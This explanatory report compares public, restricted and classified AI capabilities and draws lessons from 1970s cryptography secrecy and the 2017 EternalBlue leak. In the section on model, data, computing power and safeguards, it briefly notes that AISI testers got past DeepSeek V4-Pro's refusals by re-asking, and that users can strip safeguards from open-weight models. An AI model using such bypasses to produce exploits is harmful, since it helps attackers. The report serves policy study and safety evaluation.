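# The gap between public and classified AI capabilities, and how leaks and transfers across it affect policy

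## What separates public, restricted and classified AI, and how to measure the gap

The gap between public and classified AI capabilities is the difference between what publicly available AI systems can do and what systems inside secret government programmes can do. Restricted systems fall between the two, and a company shares them only with chosen organisations or keeps them for its own staff. In some fields, such as cryptography in the 1970s, governments were years ahead. In AI, private companies build the most capable systems and governments buy them, so either side can be ahead. An intelligence agency may use a version of a model that ordinary customers can't get, but it may also wait months for permission to install one that the public already uses.

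The gap matters for policy because legislators, regulators and outside researchers base their judgments mostly on the models they can see. If stronger models exist elsewhere, a rule written for the public ones may come too late. And when a secret tool or a company's unreleased model leaks, officials must respond to a capability few of them knew about.

### Five levels of access

Access depends largely on who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies the weights has the model.

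Open-weight models are the most accessible, since anyone can download the weights, run them on private computers and modify them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared them with models whose developers keep the weights private. The best open model of mid-2026, GLM-5.2, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the leading private models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI tested only cyber skills and does not claim that open models will keep catching up at this pace. After releasing an open model, its developer can never recall the weights, users can remove its safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse or block certain uses),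 and nobody can monitor the copies.

The company behind a public product such as ChatGPT keeps the model's weights and gives customers access through its own interface. It can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten filters or withdraw the model.

A restricted release goes only to organisations that the developer or the government has chosen. Organisations that get a model before its public release are called trusted partners. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted release to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities.

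An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released to anyone outside. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, gives the example of OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back for months another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's leading mathematics competition. OpenAI has since published a direct measurement of such a gap using log-perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to the distance on OpenAI's chart between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Log-perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so it measures only part of the difference. Internal models also carry their own risks, including theft.

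At the last level, classified deployment or development, the law restricts access to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The five levels describe who may use a model, not how capable it is. A model on a classified network (a government network with no connection to the internet, approved for secret or top-secret data) may be older than one available to the public, and the public and the military can use the same model weights at the same time.

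### Classification, clearance and dual use

In the United States, "classified" has a narrow legal meaning. Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have more often set the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13526* in 2009, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives administers it. Under the order, an authorised official may classify information only if it was produced by or for the government, or if the government owns or controls it. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The classification level depends on the severity of that damage, with "Confidential"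 for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The categories include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, so much of what an agency does with AI could qualify.

A company's internal model is normally not classified. As long as the government neither owns nor controls it, the model is a trade secret, and the company may show it to anyone.

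A clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which means their job requires that particular information. For example, an analyst who studies missile tests may not read about an agent in a foreign ministry, even with a top-secret clearance. For exceptionally sensitive matters, a few senior officials can set up special access programmes, which limit access to an even smaller group.

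Three other provisions matter for AI. Leaked information remains classified, so officials may have to keep treating it as secret even when it is widely known. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, or classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Classification normally ends after ten years, or up to twenty-five for more sensitive material, so information about an AI model would usually stay classified after the model is no longer useful.

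Dual use is a separate idea. A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes, or both helpful and harmful ones. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps the owner repair them but also helps an intruder break in. A government may therefore want to restrict a dual-use product even if it contains no secret information.

### Four meanings of "classified AI"

News reports use "classified AI" for at least four things. The simplest is a commercial model running on a classified network. The government protects the material that officials feed into the model and the answers that come out, but the model itself need not be secret. There is good evidence for this arrangement. Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and secures classified government systems. He and Horowitz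 write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on computing infrastructure and models that private companies built. Outsiders can learn of contracts and announcements, but not which questions officials ask or how often the answers are wrong.

A commercial model modified for government differs more from the public product. One example is Claude Gov, a line of models that Anthropic offers to US national security agencies. The company may have relaxed some refusals, or trained the model further on the kinds of documents analysts read. Nguyen also writes that NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum that told security agencies to adopt AI faster, includes a demand that no vendor disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Under such terms, a government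 version could stay the same while the company updates the public one, so the two would grow more different over time. Most of the public evidence about these differences comes from the vendors, and a buyer's test results may be secret.

"Classified AI" can also mean a model trained on secret data. Under the 2009 order that ISOO administers, anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information must carry the original marking over to the new document. The order's drafters had documents in mind, but a language model can sometimes repeat passages from its training text, so an agency would have good reason to treat the weights as secret too. An outsider who learned that such a model existed still could not see the data or judge how much they had improved the model.

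Classified AI in the sense of a system the government builds for itself is closest to the popular picture of a secret laboratory years ahead of industry. Nguyen suggests the opposite for general-purpose frontier models, describing the United States as a customer of a technology that it "cannot replicate". He allows that the government may remain ahead in some areas, and what he writes is compatible with narrower government systems, such as ones for sorting intercepted signals. His testimony deserves weight because of the posts he held, though a former official cannot publish everything he knows. The lack of other evidence of a secret government lead deserves less weight, since an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence is itself classified.

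### Model, data, computing power and safeguards

A better model can let one group do things with AI that another cannot. Better data, more computing power or fewer safeguards can each do the same, even when both groups have identical weights.

AISI's cyber tests show that models can do better with more computing power. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task to keep results comparable over the years. Within that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. For simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would improve results further. A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone with a modest budget can get this kind of improvement, and a government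 gains an advantage only by spending far more.

Safeguards vary widely in how much they limit what people can do with a model. A model that refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is useless to an attacker until someone gets around the refusal. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got around the refusals by asking again a few times. A public product also has safeguards outside the model, such as automatic filters and account bans, which its developer can switch off for a chosen customer without changing the model.

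The effect of better data is harder to measure from outside. An agency can give a public model its own intercepts and reports, which no one outside the agency has. This background helps the model much as it helps an experienced employee, who can do the same job far faster than a new one.

Two groups that both have "Mythos Preview" may have different capabilities, because the same name can refer to different versions of a model. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, saved at different points in its development. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, one of which no model had completed before.

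These differences call for different remedies. An agency that lacks computing power needs money and time, while one restricted by a filter needs to change its contract. Secret data cannot lawfully reach the public until it is declassified.

### What an access lag is worth

The access lag is the time between one group's first use of a capability and another's. How much the lag matters depends on how fast AI improves. The usual measure of that speed is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR devised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people first attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people take, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%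 (or 80%). A two-hour horizon at the 50% level means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need far less time.

AISI estimates from METR's figures that the time horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives roughly four months. If a group receives each new model L months after the leaders, and the horizon doubles every d months, the leaders' horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long as the group's. With d at four months, that factor is about 1.19 for a lag of 30 days, 2.8 for six months and 23 for eighteen months. If the group's model can manage one-hour tasks, the leaders' model can manage tasks of about 1 hour 11 minutes, 2 hours 50 minutes or nearly 23 hours, respectively.

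Slower trends change the long lags much more than the short ones. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for its own cyber tasks, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend. METR (2026) estimated 196 days for the whole series starting with GPT-2.

| Doubling time | Lag of 30 days | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (AISI's and Anthropic's reading) | 1.19 | 2.8 | 23 |
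| 4.7 months (AISI's cyber tasks) | 1.16 | 2.4 | 14 |
| 196 days (METR's long series) | 1.11 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

The calculation assumes smooth progress, but capability rises in steps as new models arrive. A trusted partner who gets a much stronger model 30 days early has the whole improvement for those 30 days, which can be far more than 19%. A horizon three times as long also does not make a model three times as useful or dangerous.

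The trend may also slow. Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential curves could be the early part of an S-curve, limited by chips, energy or present methods, though it thinks this unlikely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis including the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The access-lag calculation uses only the doubling time, so these errors should have little effect on it. However, no one has tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

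The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable, and AISI had only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update uses much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. METR (2026) also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

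Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that test tasks are tidier than real work and that the difference is growing. He cites company data such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in which agents' estimated success on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI's agents therefore still failed at most of these tasks months after METR had put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam's argument about task lengths is persuasive, so the hours in the worked example should not be read as a forecast of what an agency could delegate. A lag may still matter, however, since success at those tasks doubled in seven months.

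Figures based on public models may also understate the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on several weeks of access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's progress on an index of tests had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 because it counted models that the company had not yet released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Commercial secrecy can hide the gap nearly as well as classification can. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found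 most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

### How capabilities cross the gap

Knowledge, tools, people and data move between public and classified work, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. This movement is called spillover, and it has six main routes:

- Purchase brings commercial technology into secret programmes, as when an agency licenses a model and installs it on a classified network.
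- A leak carries secrets outward when someone with authorised access discloses them, whether from an agency or from a company.
- Theft works in every direction, because spies and criminals can copy an agency's tools or a company's weights without the owner losing them.
- Independent rediscovery brings secret knowledge into the open when outside researchers find it for themselves, and an agency can likewise work out what a company keeps to itself.
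- Staff who change jobs take skill and judgement with them both ways, even though the law forbids them to take classified information out.
- Declassification releases secrets to the public lawfully, on a set date or after a review.

The same four questions can be used to compare cases as different as a mathematical discovery in the 1970s and the release of a language model in 2026. The first is who was ahead, and whether the advantage lay in the model, the data, the computing power or the safeguards. The second is how long the lead lasted. This access lag runs from first use by one side to first use by the other, and if either date is secret, outsiders can give only a minimum or a range. The third is what crossed over and by which route, because a leaked document, a copied tool and an engineer who changes employers transfer very different amounts of capability. The fourth is what policy followed.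 A government that changes a rule after a leak may have planned the change beforehand, so the order of events doesn't prove that the leak caused it.

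## Secret discoveries in cryptography and their public rediscovery

In the 1970s the British and American governments knew things about cryptography that the public did not. British government cryptographers invented public-key cryptography, which now secures most online banking and shopping, several years before American academics invented it independently. In the United States, IBM and the NSA hardened a public cipher against a method of attack that outsiders later discovered for themselves and first described in print in 1990.

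### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret setting that scrambles and unscrambles the messages. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending dispatch riders across the country with padlocked briefcases full of keys. Any rider might sell the keys, and the cost rose as networks grew.

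James Ellis worked on this problem at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, in the group that protected the government's own messages. In his 1987 internal account, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone, including him, thought secure communication obviously required a shared secret. A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it at their end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the two speakers hadn't agreed on a secret beforehand. Ellis realised that the receiver could make a message secure by taking part in the encryption.

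Singh explains public-key cryptography with padlocks. Bob leaves open padlocks at post offices everywhere and keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box and locks it with one of Bob's padlocks, and then only Bob can open it. The padlock stands for a number that Bob can publish, and the key stands for a related number that he keeps secret.

In January 1970, Ellis proved in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* that such a system could exist, though he couldn't build one. He imagined enormous look-up tables filled with numbers in random order. The sender could look up an entry at once, but an eavesdropper working backwards would have to search up to 2^100 entries for a 100-bit message.

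Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. In his paper *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), the receiver multiplies two large primes, P and Q, and sends the product N to the sender. The sender writes the message as a number C, raises it to the power N and sends back the remainder after dividing by N. The receiver, who knows P and Q, can easily recover C. An eavesdropper would first have to factor N, which takes impractically long when N is large. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the same method in a slightly more general form, now called RSA.

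Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, developed a method that used powers differently. His first version, described in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), needed three transmissions for each message. In his simpler second version, both sides know a base x and a modulus q. One side chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder of x^a after division by q, and the other chooses a secret number b and sends the remainder of x^b. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and again takes the remainder. Both get the remainder of x^(ab), which they can use as a key. With x = 3, q = 17 and secret numbers 3 and 7, the two sides send 10 and 11, and both get 5. When the numbers are very large, nobody knows a fast way to recover the secret numbers from the transmitted ones. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published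 this method in November 1976.

Ellis's reference list dates both the secret and the public papers, so it is possible to calculate GCHQ's lead.

| Discovery | GCHQ paper | Public paper | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Method using two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
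| Key exchange using powers | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last figure is probably too low. Ellis writes that Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up, and counting from his first paper in January 1974 gives 2 years 10 months. Even so, the outsiders were moving faster. GCHQ took almost four years to get from the idea to a practical method, while Diffie and Hellman published the two five months apart. In October 1977 Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented another kind of public-key system, which nobody at GCHQ had anticipated, although it later proved weak.

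Ellis misjudged how close Diffie and Hellman were to a working method. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History, Ellis wrote in July 1976 that the two had little idea how to make their proposal work. They had a method about a month later. In October, NSA official Andrew Arenth filed a memorandum titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

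GCHQ nevertheless kept its own part classified for another 21 years. Singh reports that the agency was about to reveal it in 1987, when the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright published his memoir *Spycatcher* and embarrassed the government into greater caution. GCHQ finally released Ellis's history in December 1997, a few weeks after he died. By then the secrecy protected no capability, since textbooks described the method.

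### Why GCHQ made little use of its lead

Computers of the time made the method slow and expensive. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, Hannigan (2016) says the cost of distributing keys led Ellis to the idea and the cost of processing then held it back. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), Williamson guessed that agreeing on 1,600 bits of key would take about five minutes on a minicomputer. He had also "come to doubt the whole theory", because he couldn't prove the method was secure. He admitted that nobody had such a proof for ordinary ciphers either.

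The security writer Bruce Schneier offers another reason in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. He argues that because armies pass keys down a chain of command and soldiers rarely need to write to strangers, the British did not see their invention as a solution to key distribution and never thought of digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. He is wrong about key distribution, since Ellis named setting keys remotely as "one very profitable use" of such a system in his 1970 paper. He may well be right about signatures, since neither Cocks nor Williamson mentions them in his papers, whereas Rivest, Shamir and Adleman put them in their title.

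The people who most needed public-key cryptography were outside government. They were businesses and private individuals who wanted to deal securely with people they had never met, and the internet later connected millions of them. So GCHQ led in discovering the technique but perhaps not in using it. If the access lag is measured from first secret use to first public use, it may have been close to zero. Ellis deliberately left any applications out of his history, so an early secret use remains possible.

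### The Data Encryption Standard

The second case began in May 1973, when the National Bureau of Standards, a US government agency, invited the public to submit a cipher for protecting unclassified data. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that few people replied and that the bureau found none of the entries suitable. After a second invitation in August 1974, IBM submitted a design. The company had started work on ciphers because a bank wanted to protect messages to its cash machines. The NSA evaluated and advised on the design, and the bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

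Seventeen years later, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained the cipher's construction in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). DES scrambles a 64-bit block in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight substitution tables, or S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The rest of the cipher only rearranges bits and adds them together, which anyone can undo with simple algebra, so the cipher's security depends on the tables.

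The attack that worried the designers is called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits. Because the machine adds the same key bits to both, the key cancels out of the difference between them, and the attacker can follow that difference through the cipher without knowing the key. The tables make its path uncertain, but some paths are more likely than others. For example, if two inputs to the first table differ by the pattern 110100, only eight of the sixteen output differences can occur, and one of them occurs in 8 of the 32 possible input pairs. The attacker links likely differences from one round to the next. A pair of encrypted messages that ends with the predicted difference gives clues to the key.

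IBM's team chose the tables to make every such chain improbable. No output difference could occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and small changes had to spread to other tables in neighbouring rounds. The best pattern left to an attacker had about a 1 in 234 chance of holding and repeated every two rounds. Over the twelve rounds that an attacker has to predict, the chance falls to about 1 in 160 trillion. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack in public, estimated that it would need about that many chosen messages, or more than a million gigabytes of text, all encrypted by the target's own machine.

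IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Sean Murphy first published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir applied it to DES soon afterwards, so the lead lasted about sixteen years. A private company held this secret alongside the government. Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard* cites the journalist Steven Levy's report that IBM's researchers discovered the attack and the NSA asked them to keep it quiet. Walter Tuchman of IBM told Levy that his team numbered its documents and locked them in safes. Coppersmith says the technique was kept secret because it worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries by publishing it.

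The participants differ over who deserves credit for the S-boxes. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports that the NSA's Dickie George said at a conference that year, "We had to change the S-boxes". Coppersmith credits IBM's team and mentions the NSA only as an adviser. Both men agree that the purpose was to make the cipher stronger.

### Whether the suspicion was justified

IBM and the government published the full DES algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the algorithm's tables, a weakness that only the agency could exploit.

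They were wrong about the tables. Coppersmith acknowledges that he had a personal interest in saying so, but anyone can check the published tables against the rules he lists, and Hellman and his colleagues had already worked out several of the rules by studying the tables in 1976. However, the designers had not fully anticipated linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui devised in the early 1990s. It needs less text than the differential attack and lets the attacker use whatever messages the target happens to send. IBM's team had tested each output bit of the tables for the relevant weakness but, as far as Coppersmith remembers, never tested combinations of bits.

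The critics were right that the key was too short. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would get through them all in twenty hours. Diffie and Hellman sketched a key-searching machine in the mid-1970s. May's *Cyphernomicon* compares it with a later design by Michael Wiener that would have found a key in days. Coppersmith thought that trying every key was much easier than Matsui's attack. Some users made up for the short key by encrypting each message three times with two keys.

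The bureau thus adopted a cipher that was stronger against mathematical attacks than against many computers trying every key. This would have suited an agency with more computers than anyone else, but it doesn't prove that the NSA wanted a short key for this reason. In the 1970s, IBM could have defended the tables only by revealing the attack they were meant to stop. Companies whose AI models the US government judges by unpublished benchmarks face a similar difficulty, because they can't check the reasons for a result.

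### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

As academics caught up, American officials tried to control what they published. One of their tools was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* explains that the law allows federal agencies to ask the patent office to seal a patent application, and to renew the order every year. The Act can bar private inventors from disclosing work that the government neither funded nor owns, so it reaches further than ordinary classification.

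George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in 1978 for an encryption device. Wallerstein (1982) recounts the case in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a study for the National Academies. Davida risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone but federal agents how his device worked. The patent office gave no reason or end date and did not say how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October.

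NSA staff had disagreed about Carl Nicolai's scrambler. According to a passage from an internal history, reproduced in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the agency's research directorate nor its communications security directorate thought the device should be classified, and one official noted that it relied on well-known techniques. The NSA's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, asked for the order anyway. According to another passage, which a reader posted under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), Inman explained that he had decided to "err on the side of national security".

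The protests got the secrecy orders on two inventions lifted but did not change the law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2014* reported 5,520 secrecy orders in force in September 2014. That year, one inventor received a patent on anti-jamming equipment almost 37 years after applying.

Research grants gave officials another way to influence publication. In 1980 Inman warned the National Science Foundation that publishing work proposed by Rivest and Adleman could seriously harm national security. He suggested that the two men ask the NSA for money instead. The foundation funded both men, but it required Adleman to report any results that might need classifying and to delay publishing them for up to sixty days during a review. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different ones for Rivest.

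The Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included academics and the NSA's general counsel, proposed a less coercive scheme in 1981. They had considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. Under their scheme, authors would voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain its objections as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for a second opinion. Authors could ignore both the objections and the committee's opinion. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that reviewers could not separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

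By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the voluntary scheme and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The scheme caused little friction in its first year or so, but these numbers are little evidence of whether it protected any secrets, because an author with a sensitive result could decline to submit it. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The obvious examples of such papers, on public-key cryptography, had been published years before the scheme existed.

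NSA staff had expected those papers to do lasting damage. Bomgardner quotes the mathematician Robert Kibler, who predicted in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage would erode as others discovered what it knew. Bomgardner concludes that the NSA continued to do its job successfully, often with help from academics. But he was writing for the agency, and outsiders cannot count the messages it could no longer read.

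### How far the comparison with AI holds

Secret ideas in cryptography were hard to protect because rediscovering them took little time and no special equipment. Ellis thought of his proof in bed one night. Singh reports that Cocks and Williamson each needed less than an hour to find a method once they had heard of the problem. Restricting equipment could not have stopped a graduate student elsewhere from doing the same. Finding a software flaw also usually takes no more than an ordinary computer, and researchers have since tried to measure how often different people independently find the same one.

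A new idea for training AI models can spread in the same way. A frontier model is different, because building one takes enormous computing power as well as knowledge. Few organisations can do it, and those in the United States are mostly private companies. The NSA could get years ahead of universities in mathematics by employing good mathematicians, but a similar lead in general-purpose models would require data centres as large as those of the biggest AI companies. IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis is therefore a closer parallel than GCHQ's silence about public-key cryptography, because a company made the discovery, the government asked it to keep quiet, and the public used the product without knowing what had shaped it.

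But high costs have not kept competitors far behind. On AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight model of mid-2026 was only four to seven months behind the leading private ones, much less than GCHQ's six-year lead. Secrecy also loses its value faster in AI. Wallerstein notes that in 1982 the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030, while some of its equipment dated from soon after the Second World War. A paper that revealed a weakness could do harm for decades, whereas an AI model may be out of date within a year.

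The voluntary review scheme would be difficult to copy for AI. Wallerstein warned that it suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and because the NSA knew the subject well enough to judge them. AI has far more researchers, and no single agency understands all the ways their work might be used. A company can also train and sell a model without publishing a paper for reviewers to read.

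## The 2017 leak of NSA hacking tools and the rules for disclosing software flaws

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the software's maker, who will usually fix it, or stay silent and use the flaw to break into computers abroad. Until the maker learns of it, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. GCHQ exposed no one to attack in the 1970s by keeping a method of protection secret. Keeping a flaw secret is more dangerous, because the agency's own citizens run the same software and anyone else who finds the flaw can attack them. In April 2017 a group of hackers published a set of NSA tools for exploiting such flaws, and within eleven weeks two of the costliest cyberattacks on record had used them.

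### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit against the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an intruder take over a computer remotely, without a password or a click from the user. The *Washington Post* report *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (Nakashima and Timberg, 2017) cites former officials who said the agency had used it for more than five years. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but they kept it secret because the tool brought in so much intelligence.

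In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered stolen NSA tools for sale. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got them. According to Nakashima and Timberg, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch (an update that closes a flaw) on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, online for anyone to download.

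WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines by itself. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted at least 200,000 victims in 150 countries. The attack slowed within hours because Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered a web address that the program checked before doing any damage. In *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, Britain's National Audit Office (2017) found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts and reported an estimate of over 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

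NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage, which former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to Greenberg. It puts losses at $870 million for the drug maker Merck, $400 million for FedEx and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk, and gives a total of $4 billion to $8 billion for WannaCry. The worldwide totals are much less certain than the companies' figures, because nobody has published an itemised account.

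WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, but the patch protected only the computers that had it installed. Hospitals and factories often delay updates because they can interrupt work or break older programs. The audit office found that the infected health organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, even though the service's technology body had issued warnings in March and April. Microsoft had ended general support for Windows XP in 2014 and offered the public a patch for it only after WannaCry began to spread.

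NotPetya could also reach patched machines. Once inside a network, it collected passwords from a computer's memory and used them to log in to other computers, so one unpatched computer could be enough to infect a whole company. EternalBlue therefore can't account for all of NotPetya's damage. The NSA's warning to Microsoft still helped a great deal, because without it no Windows user would have had a patch when the exploit became public. A warning five years earlier would have helped more, because every new computer sold in the meantime would have come with the fix.

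### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

American agencies have used software flaws for spying since at least the 1990s. Jason Healey of Columbia University writes in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that until 2010 the NSA's director decided which flaws the agency would keep secret. That year the government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh their competing interests, or "equities", in a flaw. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that the agencies did not follow the process properly until 2014. Former White House adviser Michael Daniel told the newsletter that in those years the NSA reviewed its own finds without bringing them to the National Security Council. The NSA was using EternalBlue by 2012, so the agency alone probably made the first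 decision to keep it secret.

The White House published a revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. Dark Reading (2017) describes it as a response to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak. The leak probably hastened publication, but calls for openness had begun earlier, and a lawsuit had already led to the release of the previous charter in 2016.

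Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the departments of Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. The NSA provides the secretariat. An agency that finds a flaw submits a description and recommends keeping or disclosing it. The others have five days to say how either choice would affect them, and they vote if they cannot agree. If they choose disclosure, the agency has seven business days to inform the software's maker. If they choose secrecy, the board reviews the decision every year, or sooner if someone else starts exploiting the flaw.

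The 2017 charter sorts the board's criteria into four groups:

- Defence covers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations cover what the flaw is worth to the government, whether other means would serve, and whether disclosure would expose sources or methods.
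- Commercial interests cover the damage to relations with industry if companies learned that the government had known.
- International partnerships cover the same damage to relations with other countries.

Disclosure is the default unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy.

The government publishes little about the results. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* fills less than a page. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten they had kept secret in earlier years. ODNI could not say how many of those flaws software makers had since patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that number. Zero Day points out that ODNI also left out how many flaws the agencies kept secret, and that a 2020 law called for such appendices going back to 2018.

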